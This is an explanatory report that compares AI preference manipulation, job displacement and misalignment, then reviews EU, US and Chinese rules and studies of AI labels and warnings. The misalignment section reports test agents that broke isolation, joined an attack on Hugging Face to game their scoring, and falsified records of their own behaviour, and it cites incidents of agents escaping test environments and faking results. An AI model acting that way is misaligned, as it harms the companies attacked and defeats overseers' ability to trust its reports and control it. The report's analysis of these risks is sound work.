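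Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the first version as soon as it appeared, although the researchers had tried to account for other economic shocks. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a more reassuring study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. They compared unemployment among workers more and less exposed to AI, using five measures of exposure. Three measures showed no detectable difference, and the other two showed a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

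The two sets of results can both be right. A gap confined to people in their early twenties may hardly show up in an average for all workers, and a graduate who can't find a software job may work in a shop or go back to university, so she doesn't count as unemployed. The more serious dispute is about the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain began a similar decline in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, so something else may explain at least the start of the decline. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the whole field as being at a very early stage.

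### What has happened with misaligned agents

Until recently, much of the evidence on misalignment came from artificial tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them so they could get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. Agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

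METR's investigators had unusual access, including more than 1,000 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But they had to rely heavily on other AI systems to read this material, and those systems were often unreliable. And because the agents were taking part in a hacking exercise, their behaviour doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would break into a company.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, so the attack was not an isolated case. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and suggested it might be the last.

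The worst fear about misalignment is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The Hugging Face attack five months later makes that judgement less comforting, but it was not a loss of control in this sense, because the agents' activity wound down once many of their runs had ended.

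### The three risks compared

| | Preference manipulation | Labour displacement | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present evidence | Month-long trials found shifts in stated wants, with no proof that they last or spread across a population | A 19% employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs, but no economy-wide losses and a disputed cause | Documented incidents, including an attack by about 700 agents |
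| Reach | More than a billion users of chatbots and feeds | Mainly young workers in exposed occupations so far, potentially most workers | Mainly companies that run or encounter AI agents so far, potentially everyone |
| Severity | Mostly mild in experiments, potentially severe if it weakens people's ability to correct it | Lost income and experience, potentially widespread poverty | A real cyberattack, potentially a catastrophe |
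| Reversibility | Some effects fade, but people may not try to reverse a want they now approve of | Jobs can return, though lost early experience is hard to replace | Companies can stop an incident, but perhaps not a loss of control |
| Ease of detection | Hard, because it requires earlier measurements and a comparison group | Fairly easy through payroll records, though the cause is harder to find | Mixed, because agents leave logs but may try to falsify them |

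Preference manipulation differs from the other two risks mainly in being harder to detect. A graduate knows that she can't find work, and a company usually finds out that someone has broken into its systems, but a person whose wants have changed may feel content. Governments collect employment figures every month, but no comparable series tracks what people want and how much AI they use. Misalignment can be hard to detect too. In the METR investigation, the agents did extensive research on how to alter records of their own behaviour, and investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

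This difficulty is a good reason to look harder, but it isn't evidence of a large hidden effect. If people treated every null result as proof that the manipulation was well hidden, no finding could count against the claim. Someone who considers the risk major should be able to say which result would change their mind. A strong candidate would be a two-year trial with thousands of users that found no measurable change in what they wanted.

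Labour displacement and misalignment currently have a stronger case than preference manipulation on expected harm, because both have already had effects outside experiments. Misalignment also has the clearest route to catastrophe. Preference manipulation could contribute to catastrophe through the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but this route has more steps and less evidence for each.

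The strongest reason to rank preference manipulation highly is the value of further research. Most experiments on AI influence haven't measured what people want, and companies have little reason to start measuring it on their own. Bengio and colleagues point out that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Slow changes in what people want fit all three descriptions. The benefit of more research is still uncertain because it might find that the problem is small, but that would be useful to know before governments write rules for it.

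### How experts and the public see the risks

Experts have rarely ranked preference manipulation as a separate risk. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses eight risks without ranking them in its summary, and preference manipulation does not fit neatly into either of the two closest ones. The report treats the first, influence and manipulation, as malicious use, such as a propaganda campaign. The second, harm to human autonomy, includes over-reliance on AI and the effects of companion apps. Bengio and colleagues write that these apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increasing loneliness and less social contact. A feed that changes users' tastes because its training happens to reward the change is neither malicious use nor over-reliance.

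For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to map where experts disagree. In spring 2024, 22 European policymakers, academics and other specialists picked up to three risks they considered most prominent for democratic societies.

| Risk | Experts who chose it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 12 |
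| Disinformation, filter bubbles and targeted political messages | 10 |
| Bias and discrimination | 9 |
| Erosion of citizens' knowledge and epistemic agency | 7 |
| Job displacement, unemployment and inequality | 7 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 5 |
| Safety and security of advanced AI | 5 |
| Opaque AI systems | 4 |

Epistemic agency is people's control over how they form their beliefs. It tied with job displacement at seven votes, two more than the safety of advanced AI. This is weak evidence that influence over people deserves at least an equal rank, because the margin is small and the list offered no option about changing what people want. The question about democracy also favoured risks to public debate. The survey took place more than two years before the Hugging Face attack, and the same experts might answer differently now.

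Public concern focuses on similar problems, such as the misuse of AI during elections, which 40 per cent of European voters feared, according to Tech Policy Press. That figure does not show whether people worry about AI influence more than about losing their jobs. It also measures concern about deliberate interference in politics. A voter who fears a fake video may never have considered whether her music app has changed her taste, so polls about elections are a poor guide to how seriously the public would take preference manipulation.

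### Where the risks overlap

The three risks are hard to rank separately because some cases of preference manipulation are also cases of misalignment. If a chatbot trained on human approval learns to earn it by changing its users' preferences, it is pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend.

The Hugging Face attack was a technical version of the same problem. The agents had an impossible task, so they looked for ways to tamper with the program that scored them. When a chatbot is trained on thumbs-up ratings, its users do the scoring, and changing what they want is one way to tamper with the scorer. Both kinds of tampering raise the score without improving the work. The agents planned their attack explicitly, whereas a chatbot could learn to influence its users through training without any plan.

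Qiu and colleagues criticise current training methods for treating human feedback as something the AI can't influence. If that assumption is wrong, a developer may see rising approval and conclude that the model has become better aligned, when its users' preferences have changed instead. Preference manipulation would then be an example of misalignment and also make misalignment harder to detect. But the two problems only partly overlap. When an advertiser deliberately uses AI to create a craving, the system is doing what its owner intended, and misaligned agents can attack a company without changing what anyone wants.

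Labour displacement and preference manipulation are linked through money. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so what people want strongly influences what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence would shrink if AI replaced workers and their wages fell. Companies that profited from the change could also use their wealth to persuade the public to support more automation. People might then accept losing their work partly because the companies that replaced them had influenced what they wanted.

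The effect could also go the other way, since advertisers have little reason to create cravings in people who can't afford to buy anything. Political campaigns and governments would still have reason to influence them, as long as they could vote or protest.

Because of these overlaps, work on one risk can reduce another. A developer who stops a chatbot from gaining reward by changing its users removes both a cause of preference manipulation and a form of misalignment. But retraining programmes for displaced workers would do nothing about either, and a rule against manipulative advertising would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

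## What do existing laws forbid or require?

The European Union, the United States and China all restrict some kinds of AI influence, but very few of their rules address influence on what people want. The EU bans manipulative AI if it distorts someone's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. American laws mostly deal with deceptive business practices, disclosure and products for children. China's rules on human-like chatbots, at least as first drafted, come closest to protecting people's desires, because they restrict products designed to make users dependent.

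### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, prohibits several practices, two of which concern influence. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques on anyone. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

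National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which also describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Neither ban appears to have led to a public fine so far.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the two bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the bans mean (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

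Article 5(1)(a) has four main elements, and an authority would have to establish all of them in the case of the woman who used a companion app for a year and came to prefer the chatbot's company to her friends'.

| Element | A version the ban could cover | A version that probably escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The app makes her feel guilty whenever she leaves | The app is attentive and good company |
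| Impaired decision | A false story about the chatbot's suffering leads her to cancel a holiday | She makes hundreds of small choices, each with a clear head |
| Changed behaviour | She stops seeing her friends | She sees them as often as before, but would rather be at home with the app |
| Significant harm | She becomes severely depressed | She is content |

### Technique

Messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, like those De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, would probably count as manipulative. The app's constant praise for the woman's independence might also count, if it worked by taking advantage of her loneliness.

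The European Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly, although the word seems to require intent. Under its guidelines, a system can use a purposefully manipulative technique even if no human meant it to, for example because it learned to game human-feedback training. That would cover chatbots like the ones Williams and Carroll trained on simulated users. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions against significant harm.

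The guidelines also define subliminal techniques broadly, including both images that flash by too quickly to notice and influence whose effect on a person's values or opinions she doesn't notice. This is one of the few places where the guidelines mention values, and the definition would fit a feed that gradually changed someone's tastes. But it concerns only the first element, so the authority would still have to establish the other three.

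Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself under the guidelines, even when AI personalises it. An example they give of manipulative advertising is a system that secretly reads a shopper's emotions and offers her products at a higher price when she is most likely to buy. An advertiser would be doing something similar if it used a chatbot conversation to find the week when a newly divorced man felt least attractive.

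### Decision and behaviour

The second element is the hardest to apply to a gradual change in what someone wants. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. When the woman turns down an invitation in the eleventh month, she has all the relevant facts and chooses what she now prefers. She would have chosen differently a year earlier, but it is hard to name the decision that the app impaired.

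The European Commission offers a possible way around this by saying that an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. If the company knew that heavy users tended to drift away from their friends and didn't tell her, her repeated decisions to keep using the app were arguably uninformed. But the company could then answer the complaint by adding a warning and leaving the app otherwise unchanged.

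The third element is a change in behaviour, so a changed desire alone isn't enough. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warned, while the law was still under negotiation, that a system could distort someone's preferences but harmfully change their behaviour only much later. The company would escape oversight in the meantime.

The guidelines partly address that concern. They don't require the system to have distorted anyone's behaviour yet if there is enough evidence that it is likely to, and the timing of the harm doesn't matter. They mention addiction-like behaviour as an example. An authority could therefore act before the woman stopped seeing her friends, but it would need good evidence that the app was likely to have that effect. The month-long trials of chatbots mostly measured what people said they would choose, rather than what they went on to do.

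An authority would also need to show a plausible causal link. The guidelines exclude harm caused by outside factors the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control, such as unknown events in a user's private life. If the woman had moved to a new city during the year, the company could blame the move, and without a comparison group the authority would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Significant harm

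The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and note that psychological harm can build up slowly. In one of their examples, a companion app could be illegal because it makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide. In another, a companion app with a human-like design that makes people use it more falls outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". The woman's app lies between the two, and the guidelines don't explain how to tell a healthy attachment from an unhealthy one.

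Small effects on very large numbers of people are probably outside the ban too. The European Commission considers how many people are affected, but says the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. A feed that slightly narrowed the tastes of 50 million people would not meet that condition. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results, so the definition is less useful for testing a model before release, when testers can examine only its behavior.

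Because of this focus on results, the guidelines place even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to give up smoking outside the ban. If the chatbot works by weakening their desire for cigarettes, it clearly manipulates their preferences. But under the guidelines, the temporary discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm, and the long-term benefit outweighs it. Anyone who objects to the process itself couldn't rely on Article 5 here, although other EU laws might still apply.

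### Children and lonely adults

Article 5(1)(b) drops the requirement that the system impair an informed decision, because the people it protects may be less able to make one. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions, encourages a child to become unhealthily attached to it and distorts the child's understanding of real relationships. If the woman with the companion app were 14, an authority could rely on that example without identifying a decision that the app had impaired. It would still have to show distorted behaviour and likely significant harm, but the Commission recommends a precautionary approach to children, because a risk that adults might accept can be unacceptable for a child.

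Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b). According to the guidelines, anyone may experience it, so it isn't a "specific social or economic situation". Exploiting a lonely adult can still break Article 5(1)(a), but then the authority must also prove that the person's decision was impaired. This is an awkward gap, since loneliness is an obvious reason for an adult to try a companion app.

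### Would it help to add "preferences" to the Act?

*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the European Parliament's text of June 2023, proposed that the law expressly prohibit AI systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. The final Act still refers only to behaviour.

Adding the word would mean that the law no longer excludes a case merely because behaviour is unchanged, as with the woman who still sees her friends out of duty but has stopped wanting to. The authority would still have to prove a manipulative technique, an impaired decision and significant harm, and it would need a measurement of what she wanted before she installed the app. The proposed definition of a preference is also very wide, covering any conscious or unconscious process that leads to liking or disliking something. A catchy tune in an advertisement could change a preference in this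 sense, so distinguishing manipulation from ordinary life would depend almost entirely on the other conditions.

Expanding the list of harms might matter more. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, written about an earlier draft, recommended adding harm to a person's time and harm to their autonomy. A woman who is content with her chatbot has suffered no obvious psychological or financial harm, but she may have lost some control over how she spends her evenings. If the Act covered harm to autonomy, regulators would need a way to decide when a loss of it was significant. The same article criticized the draft for covering only subliminal techniques, and the final Act covers others as well.

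In 2022, Franklin and colleagues suggested another starting point: people's views about how they are willing to be changed, which they called preference-change preferences. Most people accept learning and deliberate efforts to improve their own character, and reject manipulation and induced addiction. A law based on these views would regulate how preferences are changed, but many cases would still be disputed, such as an exercise app that nags a user who half wants it to.

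### The code for developers of the largest models

The AI Act also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under its safety chapter, as CSET explains, companies must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and cyberattacks.

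The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the definition of harmful manipulation, which is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This definition leaves out preferences too, and the word "strategic" fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot whose training has gradually taught it to flatter. The definition doesn't clearly require developers to test for preference change, but the code also asks companies to look for further systemic risks, including risks to public mental health and fundamental rights, and a developer could test for preference change under one of those headings.

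Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but Euronews (2025) reports that it must still obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

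The safety chapter applies to very few companies. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that this would affect only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the focus on the most advanced ones. The chapter also covers only models, not the products that other companies build with them. A start-up that turns a small model into a companion app therefore has no duties under it, even if the app is far more manipulative than ChatGPT.

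### Deceptive interfaces, TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online intermediaries, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, this ban applies even without significant harm. The law also requires platforms to explain how their feeds work, and the largest services to assess their risks.

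In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for violating Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act with blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts X had verified. Article 25 probably doesn't cover most companion apps, because it applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and conversations with a companion are private.

The European Commission's case against TikTok is closer to preference manipulation. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed, and argued that a constant supply of new videos fuels the urge to keep scrolling. The case relies on TikTok's duty to assess and reduce risks to its users, not on Article 25. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding imposes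 no penalty, but a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Other EU laws may be easier to use against a companion app. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, and the law doesn't require significant harm. An app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye might already break it. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million under data-protection law. The fine was for using people's data without a proper legal basis and not checking their ages, not for changing what users wanted.

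The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to update consumer law to address problems such as addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and national governments then have to agree on a text, which usually takes years, so as of December 2026 the act imposes no duties.

### China's rules on human-like AI

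Since 15 July 2026, China has had rules in force on chatbots that imitate human personality and communicate with users emotionally. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. It also banned using emotional traps to push people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Under the draft, children would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

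The rule on design goals fits the woman's situation better than anything in the AI Act. An authority applying it as drafted wouldn't need to find an impaired decision or prove serious harm. Company documents showing that the app's designers had set out to replace their users' friends would be enough. The rule would be less useful against a company that trained its chatbot on user approval and got the same result, because dependence was never the goal. The EU's reading of Article 5 is stronger in that case because it covers manipulation that a system learned by itself.

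The draft regulated technique and design, with extra protection for children and older people. It also required training data to reflect "core socialist values". A government that decides which emotional influences are harmful can favour its own influence, so other countries would have reason to copy the limits on design but not the requirements on content. As of December 2026, the rules have been in force for less than six months, so there has been little time to see how strictly officials apply them.

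### American consumer and child-protection laws

The United States has no federal law on AI manipulation. The most important general power is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It would be easy to show deception if a chatbot falsely claimed to be human to sell a subscription. The woman's case would be difficult, because she could have deleted the app and may not think she has been injured.

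In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from engagement, design characters and measure harm, especially to children and teenagers. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse any company of breaking the law. Its most valuable result could be internal data on how users change over time, if the companies have collected any.

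States have passed more specific laws.

| Law | Main rule | What it governs | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Companies must regularly tell users that they aren't talking to a human, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Design, for all ages | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Similar duties, plus reminders for children to take a break and limits on sexual content | Design, with stricter rules for children | Injured users can sue |
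| New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024 | No addictive feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent | Design, by age group | Begins 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules |
| California's SB 976, signed in 2024 | A similar limit on children's feeds | Design, by age group | An appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 |

The companion laws would do little for the woman. Her app could remind her every three hours that it isn't human, respond well to any mention of suicide, and still replace her friends. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines also use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that restriction before the bill passed.

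Juries have gone further than legislators. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The companies disputed the verdict. Thousands of similar claims are pending, and courts use early trials like this one to estimate what the rest are worth. That same week in March, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer law, in a case mostly about misleading the public on children's safety.

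The Los Angeles plaintiff described an urge she wished she didn't have, like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A jury could see that she had been harmed and that she objected. A user who had come to approve of her habit would have no reason to sue, so lawsuits will tend to miss the most complete changes in what people want. A verdict about one person is also weak evidence of how the apps affect everyone else.

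### Free speech

Technology companies have challenged many of these American laws under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, arguing that choosing and ordering posts is expression, much like editing a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards. But it left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. The feeds that matter most for preference manipulation may be of this kind, because they predict clicks or viewing time and apply few of the platform's own standards.

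The appeals court that considered California's SB 976 relied partly on this uncertainty. It refused to block the law's limits on children's feeds because NetChoice, an industry group, hadn't shown that the feeds covered were generally expressive. It did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from children by default, which it treated as a restriction on content.

Companies facing lawsuits also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles avoided it by blaming features such as infinite scrolling rather than the videos themselves. This distinction is hard to maintain, because infinite scrolling probably wouldn't addict anyone if the videos were dull. The distinction matters less for chatbots, which write their own messages.

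Courts haven't settled whether those messages are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered the case of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, and the judge said she wasn't prepared to accept that at that early stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

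A law that directly banned AI from changing what people want would face a much stronger objection than any of these. Sermons, novels and campaign speeches are all meant to change what people want, and American courts strongly protect them. A legislature could avoid much of that objection by targeting false claims, features that make it hard to leave, or products for children. But under such a law, a truthful, pleasant chatbot could still legally replace an adult's friends.

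## Does telling users, or giving them control, protect them?

In most experiments, telling people about an AI system's influence has done little to reduce it, although researchers have mainly measured opinions and beliefs rather than wants. Giving people control over a feed is more promising because it changes what the system shows them, but it helps only the people who use the controls.

A company could tell its users that they are talking to an AI, that someone paid for a message, what the system is designed to achieve, or how their choices have changed since they joined. Each disclosure could weaken some of their preferences and leave others unchanged.

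| What the user learns | A want it could weaken | A want it would probably leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Wanting a chatbot's company because it claims to have been through a divorce | Wanting to talk to it again because talking to software helped |
| Someone paid for the message | Wanting a shoe because a seemingly neutral adviser praised it | Craving the shoe after seeing it every day for a month |
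| What the system optimises | Wanting to keep up with a feed because its posts seem to be the most important news | Enjoying the outrage clips that the feed selects |
| How the user's choices have changed | A habit she hadn't noticed and dislikes | A habit she now approves of |

### Labels that identify an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest kind of label on 1,601 Americans. Each person rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of it and rated their support again. The researchers told some people that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

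The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only about 0.1 points compared with no label and, given the margin of error, a reduction of more than about 1.7 points is unlikely. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it.

The AI label included the word "expert", which may have made it more reassuring than a plain label. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people had firm views on, and used messages that relied on evidence and expert opinion. They suggest that a label might matter more for emotional or personal messages, which are closer to what a companion app writes.

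Labels affect what people believe in some settings. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people distrust such headlines even when they are true, which makes the labels a poor form of protection. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, points out that an AI label shows how the content was made, not whether it is accurate.

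The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that labelling content as AI-generated "has not proven effective at reducing manipulation". It cites Gallegos and colleagues, along with two studies that examined rather different things. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements tailored to the reader's personality, and found that the warnings did not remove the tailored advertisements' advantage over untailored ones. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared types of label for AI-generated media, mainly out of concern about misinformation. The report's conclusion is therefore reasonable for persuasion, but it doesn't settle whether labels could prevent a lasting change in what someone wants.

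Experience with AI may not protect people either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as other people. But the study it cites tested whether people could tell a chatbot from a human, and someone who fails that test might still notice flattery.

### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

The strongest evidence against relying on warnings comes from two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They followed a 2023 experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. People whose AI writing assistant favoured one side moved towards it, both in their writing and in a later survey.

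*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two newer experiments. People wrote a short essay in a purpose-built word processor while the assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Essay topic | Standardised testing in schools | The death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
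| Assistant | GPT-3.5, in favour of testing | GPT-4, leaning liberal or conservative depending on the topic |
| Opinions measured | After writing | Weeks before writing, and again afterwards |
| Comparison | Writing without help, or after reading a list of the AI's arguments | Writing without help |
| Warnings | None | Before writing for some people, straight afterwards for others |

In the first experiment, people who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. The assistant also had more effect than the list of arguments, so the shift didn't come only from reading new information.

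About 30 per cent of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to refuse the words, so they may have differed from the group that wrote alone. Still, the result casts doubt on whether people can protect themselves just by refusing the suggestions.

In the second experiment, people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote without it didn't change. Neither the warning before writing nor the explanation afterwards reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed a small benefit but would probably have detected a large one.

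The wording of the warnings may matter. Dolan and Scientific American say the researchers told people that the assistant was biased, but Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the disclaimer to ChatGPT's much vaguer notice that it can make mistakes. Most people with the assistant had not noticed a problem themselves. About three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

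*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests one reason warnings fail. Writers stopped searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluated and developed the AI's. If this explanation is right, a warning can make a writer doubt a suggestion, but it doesn't supply the idea she would have had without it. Williams-Ceci mentions other possibilities, such as people inferring their views from what they have just written, but her experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

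The researchers wonder whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. The published experiments did not test either remedy.

The experiments measured opinions over a short period, so they show that warnings can fail to stop a change in attitude, but they didn't test changes in desire. The same warnings probably wouldn't work much better against a craving, because users would have even less to check.

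### Labels on sponsored answers

A label on an advertisement gives the reader a reason to discount the seller's claims. OpenAI's rules require labels on advertisements in ChatGPT, and people seem to want at least that. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6 per cent considered advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and only 4.2 per cent considered them acceptable. Many worried about hidden advertising. The sample was tiny, and the survey did not test whether labels work.

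*LLMAdBench* (2026) records which version of an answer people prefer when the content stays the same but the advertisement's position changes, with and without a "Sponsored" label. It suggests the label could matter because an advertisement may read smoothly when unlabelled but feel intrusive once the reader knows what it is. If so, a company that trained its chatbot on users' approval might have an incentive to make the label less noticeable.

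But preferring one answer to another is different from wanting the product. To test whether labels protect people's wants, researchers could show users the same advertisements for several weeks, label the advertisements for a random half, and ask everyone a month later which products they wanted and why.

### Reminders that a companion isn't human

New York and California require some companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) similarly recommends making clear that the chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. It found that people who disclosed more to companion chatbots had lower well-being, but this is a correlation, and unhappy people may simply disclose more.

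A reminder that a chatbot is software could help people who have started to believe that it is conscious or cares about them. But it gives no new information to people who already know this and like talking to it, such as the participants in Shi and colleagues' ChatGPT trial who came to favour a chatbot for personal problems.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could even harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their concern that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who turns to a chatbot because he has nobody else may find it painful to be told during a crisis that it isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful,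 researchers say* adds that the danger probably depends on the subject and is lower in less emotional conversations.

This opinion paper gives a plausible reason for caution but doesn't show how often reminders hurt anyone. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Until those studies exist, a law that requires the same message every three hours is largely a guess, and a reminder at the start of a conversation seems safer than one that interrupts a user who is confiding something personal.

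### Showing people how they have changed

Of these disclosures, only a record of someone's past choices directly concerns a change in what she wants. But it could mislead her badly, because her choices also depend on what the system offers.

The user of the hypothetical video app clicks on 40 per cent of the documentaries she sees and 10 per cent of the outrage clips. Suppose the app shows her 80 documentaries and 20 clips in January, then 20 documentaries and 80 clips in June.

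| | Clicks on documentaries | Clicks on clips | Clips as a share of her clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32 | 2 | 6% |
| June, same taste | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| June, if she now clicks on 60% of clips | 8 | 48 | 86% |

A notice that clips had risen from 6 to 50 per cent of her viewing would suggest that her tastes had changed, when only the mix of videos the app offered her had. A better notice would show how that mix had changed and how often she clicked on each kind of video when it was offered. It could also repeat what she said she wanted when she joined.

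But seeing an old answer may make her cling to it, which was also a problem in *PRISM-X*. So the notice should ask whether she approves of the change, not tell her to go back. A company would also have to keep a long record of her behaviour, which some users would reasonably refuse.

### The European right to another feed

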